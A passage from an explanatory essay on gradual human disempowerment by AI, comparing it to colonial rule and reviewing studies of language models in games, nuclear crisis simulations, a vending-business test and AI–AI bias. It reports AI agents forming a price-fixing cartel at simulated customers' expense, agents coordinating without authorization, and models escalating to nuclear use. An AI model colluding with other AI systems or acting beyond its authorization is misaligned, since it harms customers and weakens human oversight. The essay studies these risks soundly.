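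But the Nizam signed a treaty with a government that wanted his powers. Anyone could read in the treaty which powers Britain took, and he could at least complain that Britain had exceeded the terms. In the process that Kulveit and Douglas describe, there may be no treaty and no ruler on the other side. Authority passes to software that several companies supply and many offices use. Whereas Britain claimed final authority for itself under paramountcy, a parliament would still have the legal right to take authority back from the AIs, but would find it hard to do without them.

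The Nizam also kept taxing his subjects and needed them to farm, so colonial rule is a poor model for Kulveit and Douglas's central worry that institutions will stop needing people. Settler colonies are somewhat closer, because settlers wanted the land far more than the labor of the people living on it.

In their account, peaceful, law-abiding competition between AI companies drives the transfer of decisions. Hanson's common law could therefore work as he hopes, with no theft or war, and humans could still lose most of their influence. Critics can reply that voters and owners would notice this and stop it, as they have regulated other technologies. That seems likely if the losses are sudden and visible, but less likely if there are thousands of small ones that each save somebody money.

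### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of these arguments concern AIs that do not exist yet. A few recent studies test smaller parts of the arguments using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against standard strategies from game theory. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven tournaments and about 32,000 decisions. Google's models tended to exploit cooperative opponents. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's was the quickest to forgive. Models from rival developers can therefore cooperate, but they differ a good deal in how they do it. The game had no third party for them to exploit together.

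Payne found much less restraint in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models from the same companies played the leaders of hostile nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of them, and no model surrendered. The models were role-playing in a war story, which may have encouraged escalation. Still, the results are some evidence that AIs would not easily make peace with each other.

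A test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated vending-machine businesses, comes closer to a bargain among rivals at someone else's expense. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a human directing each one. In February 2026 the company reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, had recruited its three competitors, including a model from OpenAI, into a price-fixing scheme that customers would have paid for. When the OpenAI model ran short of stock, Claude sold it chocolate bars at a markup of up to 75 percent, so the alliance did not stop one member from exploiting another. Human cartels behave like this too. The agents were seeking profit as instructed, the customers were simulated, and the test gave the agents no chance to gain power over people.

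METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated in ways nobody had authorized. This is good evidence that agents can organize themselves without being told to. But the agents all came from one developer, so the report doesn't show that rival companies' systems would restrain themselves for each other's benefit.

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues looked for something subtler, a tendency to favor other AIs over people. They adapted a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive similar applications under different names. They gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same kind of item (a consumer product, scientific paper or film), one written by a human and one by a language model, and asked which item to choose. Because models often favor whichever option comes first, the researchers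 showed each pair in both orders.

When GPT-4 both wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices, it picked the item with the AI description about nine times in ten for products, nearly eight in ten for papers and seven in ten for films. Thirteen human research assistants who made similar choices picked the AI version a little over a third of the time for products and about six times in ten for papers and films. If GPT-4 had preferred the AI descriptions only because they were better by human standards, its choices should have been closer to the humans' choices, especially for products.

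The study's human comparison group had only thirteen people, and the models it used are now old. Its results don't show that the models wanted to help other AIs or rule humans. A model may prefer a certain style because it learned to write in that style, without identifying who wrote the text. Yet this bias could matter for the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit, who also worked on the study, describes. If companies let such models choose suppliers or screen job applicants, people who write their own proposals and applications would lose work to people who have an AI write them, and eventually perhaps to AIs that need no human client.
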